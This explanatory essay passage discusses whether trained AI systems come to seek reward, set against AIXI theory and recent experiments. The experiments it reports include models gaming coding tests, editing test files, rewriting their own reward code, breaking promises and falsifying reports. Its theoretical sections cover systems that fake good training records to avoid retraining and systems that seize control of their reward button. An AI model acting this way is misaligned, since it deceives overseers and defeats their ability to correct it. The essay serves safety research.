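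Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs is more inclined to expect trained systems to seek reward. His essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) argues that AIXI describes agents at about the right level of detail for safety work. AIXI contains a predictor, and Wyeth thinks pretrained networks are close to predictors whose internals nobody can read. He concedes that reinforcement learning does not produce a separate planner that people could inspect, so designers may have less access than the theory assumes.

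In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that AIXI does not account for inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the objective its developers trained it on. Wyeth replied that AIXI has a similar problem. It has to learn how its environment issues reward, and a bad hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave it permanently wrong about this, so that it looks like an agent with the wrong goal. The analogy is limited, because when AIXI acts on a false belief about reward and receives none, it gets evidence against that belief, whereas a system that wants something else has no false belief to correct.

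Wyeth also replied that trained systems may come to pursue reward after all. Developers want systems that keep learning while they work for weeks. Such a system would probably undergo many weight updates during a single task and could work out from them how well it was doing. Developers might also show it its rewards. If it were trained on a very wide range of tasks, reward would be the one thing they all had in common.

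Wyeth listed three ways this could fail. The system's goal might stop making sense when training ends and people start using the system. A system that became superintelligent might reflect on itself and stop caring about reward. Or it might have pursued a stand-in for reward all along, until something like a new year or a new president meant that the stand-in no longer matched reward. Discussions with Michael Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the last two. He asks why a change of date would upset a system's goal but not its skills. A system that generalises well enough to be dangerous might also generalise well enough to keep pursuing reward. He says he is still confused about this, and doesn't think anyone should proceed as if there were no problem.

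A trained agent can keep its skills in a new situation but fail to pursue what it was rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a small experiment in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but often ran past the coin. During training, it had lost reward for every clumsy jump but never for running right.

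Training with the coin in many different places largely fixes this, which supports Wyeth's argument. But in almost every episode of any training run, passing the tests, pleasing the grader, and having a high number stored at the end go together. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward seeking plausible also make a family of similar motives plausible. The problem resembles the one about the camera and the box, except that here the training data leave open the system's goal as well as its beliefs. AIXI's goal is fixed by its definition, which has it maximise the number.

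### Reward as a message

A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement objected to the comparison for a different reason. The commenter argued that developers use reward to tell a system what they want, whereas AIXI solves a problem in which reward doesn't have to mean anything. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that AIXI-like agents will interfere with their reward didn't surprise the commenter, since such agents ignore from the outset what reward is meant to communicate. People know that they perceive the world through their senses, yet they still learn what other people want.

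Suppose a learner wants to do what its supervisor wants, and it is 99 percent sure that the supervisor doesn't want paper in front of the camera. Somebody puts a sheet there with a 1 on it, and the reward goes to 1. The paper would have produced that reward whatever the supervisor wanted, so the learner remains 99 percent sure, whereas AIXI would try to keep the paper there.

The commenter added that developers have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel because this combination conveys to the system what they want, and that they will lengthen the episodes only as far as this remains true. The commenter would take the AIXI picture more seriously if shown a series of agents, each better than the last at working out what people want, in which the final one ignores the signal as AIXI does.

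This describes well what developers use reward for, but the weight update contains only the number $R$, not the reason anyone gave it. A network might learn to treat reward as evidence of people's wishes, but only if training favours this over every other way of earning the same reward. The message itself is also unclear. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. So the objection gives a reason why trained systems needn't resemble AIXI, but it doesn't show that they understand the message as intended.

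### Cheating, approval and control

When people report that an AI system gamed its tests, they may mean different things. Suppose a coding system earns reward when its program passes a set of tests.

- It might cheat on the task by writing a program that simply returns the expected answers. It could do this out of habit, without any idea of a grader.
- It might seek the grader's approval, doing whatever it believes the grader rewards and changing its behaviour when that belief changes.
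- It might plan to control the reward mechanism, by taking over the computer that stores its score and stopping people from undoing this.

The case that AIXI would harm people depends on control, whereas the plentiful evidence from trained systems is of cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers' own documents report cheating in recent leading models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But a cheating rate doesn't reveal a system's motive, since a low rate could mean that the system cares about the task or that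 it thinks somebody is checking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish approval seeking from other motives. A system that seeks approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They should behave differently once they believe the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

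Stating such a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that. So the researchers instilled the beliefs by further training on invented documents, such as memos, articles and meeting transcripts. The documents describe what various people and programs prefer but never how an AI behaves, so the model has no example of AI behaviour to imitate.

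For each comparison they trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 documents each. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and the users prefer the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of approval seeking is then

$$R(\text{grader wants }f,\text{ users don't})-R(\text{users want }f,\text{ grader doesn't})$$

where $R$ is now the share of answers in which the model uses $f$. A positive result means that the model leans towards the grader. The conflict is essential. In earlier trials with only one party's preference in the documents, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

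They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, without its safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using three harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Testing every pair in both directions required 36 trained copies per stage, or 144 in all. On average over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other three, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, including one of ordinary programming exercises.

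In another experiment, on honesty, the model could complete a programming task only with a restricted tool, and it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
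|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 percent rate isn't evidence that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader valued honesty lowered the rate to just 9 percent, even though the model also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

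### How far to trust the result

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible. Still, the error is a reason to trust the change in score between stages more than the score at any one stage.

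A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one matter of style, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. Kimi K2.5's shift rose only from 2 points to 15. So training that rewards cheating can also increase approval seeking, but the size of the increase differed greatly between these two models.

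The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents or settings were unsuitable, because they had needed many attempts to get the procedure working. The Olmo result is therefore hard to interpret, but the need for so much adjustment is also a reason to be more cautious about positive results. It is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally produces approval seekers.

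Even so, the o3 experiment counts against the expectation that reward would remain at most a minor concern of trained systems. But it doesn't meet the conditions under which Turner said he would be wrong. In a separate set of tests designed to reveal reward seeking, the o3 models acted to please the grader in about 40 percent of runs, well short of the required 70 percent, and pleasing a grader is not the same as influencing the reward signal. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

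There is less evidence about whether trained systems seek control of the mechanism that produces their reward. Redwood's models edited the test files and so changed the program that computes their reward, which is reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Hu and colleagues mention models that learned to trick an AI judge by impersonating it. But a model can do either within one episode, without planning to keep people away from the mechanism afterwards. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious forms of gaming and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward code. The model did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

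None of these experiments shows a system planning to defend its control of its reward mechanism against people over a long period. But the systems had little reason to do so, because their rewards ended with the episode. The experiments therefore don't show what a system with longer-lasting rewards would do.

### What kind of training favours reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward seeking.

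If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly among 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 tasks, that limit falls to 10. The strategy "find out what the grader checks" can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes in both cases, provided that what the system learns on one task carries over to the others.

*Physics of RL*, an informal post, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. In the model, each tenfold drop in the initial probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

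However, training on varied tasks favours anything that works across them. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, and it isn't reward seeking. Honestly trying to do what the user asked is another general strategy. Variety alone doesn't favour either that strategy or pleasing the grader over the other, but when the grader makes mistakes, training favours pleasing the grader.

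Suppose a system is a thousand times less likely to reason about the grader than to just try to do the task, and that both approaches earn the same reward except when the grader makes a mistake. If each mistake raises the odds of reasoning about the grader by 10 percent, the two approaches become equally likely after about 73 mistakes. If the grader makes a mistake in one episode out of a hundred, that takes about 7,300 episodes. If it never made a mistake, the odds would stay the same as they were after pretraining. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that developers who want to avoid reward seeking should worry about how often their graders reward the wrong thing as well as how varied the training is.

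### If trained systems want something else

Wyeth accepts that studying AIXI leads him to think more about controlling a system than about giving it good values. If trained systems don't pursue reward, the AIXI model leaves out some dangers. AIXI might deceive people to get more reward, but it never has a reason to protect its goal from retraining, because nothing in its model of the world can change how it chooses. A trained system that wanted something other than reward could earn high reward during training so that its developers would leave its goal alone. A perfect training record would then be little evidence of how the system would behave later.

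AIXI also has one goal in every situation, so it is a poor guide to a system whose aims change with the context. Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment behind current systems' score-chasing as "still somewhat incoherent".

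Several of the safety theorems fail if the agent doesn't care about reward. Golden Handcuffs deters an agent with the prospect of an enormous negative reward, but this wouldn't deter a system that wants clean streets rather than reward. BoMAI's sealed room removes any motive to influence the outside world only because the agent wants nothing except reward in the current episode. If a system in the same room cared about the outside world, it would have a reason to persuade the operator to do something there.

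Limits on an agent's actions are more robust than limits on its incentives. Cohen and colleagues describe a cautious imitator that never takes an action with higher probability than the trusted person it imitates would. If someone found a practical way to build this imitator, and a separate program kept a system close to it, the limit would apply whatever the system's goals were.

Some of the arguments for danger don't depend on reward either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are about agents that care about the state of the universe rather than reward. The calculation of how much an agent gains by prolonging a perfect reward also applies to any steady benefit that an accident or an opponent could end, such as clean streets. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can keep any Bayesian planner following a given policy if the planner's goal has a worst possible score and an environment can deliver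 that score forever. Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem would cover a goal acquired in training only if the theorem's independence conditions held, and a goal shaped by the training environment probably violates them.

All these results assume an agent that maximises something. Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument makes a weaker assumption, but applying it to trained systems would still require showing which settings training tends to produce.

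An AI might try to take control of the reward button whether it resembles AIXI or fits Turner's picture. In Turner's 2022 essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI that cared about something other than reward would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. AIXI would take the button in order to press it. Operators who still held the button could perhaps get AIXI to cooperate for a while by giving it the maximum reward for honest work. This wouldn't work on Pope's AI, because each reward would further change the values it was trying to protect.
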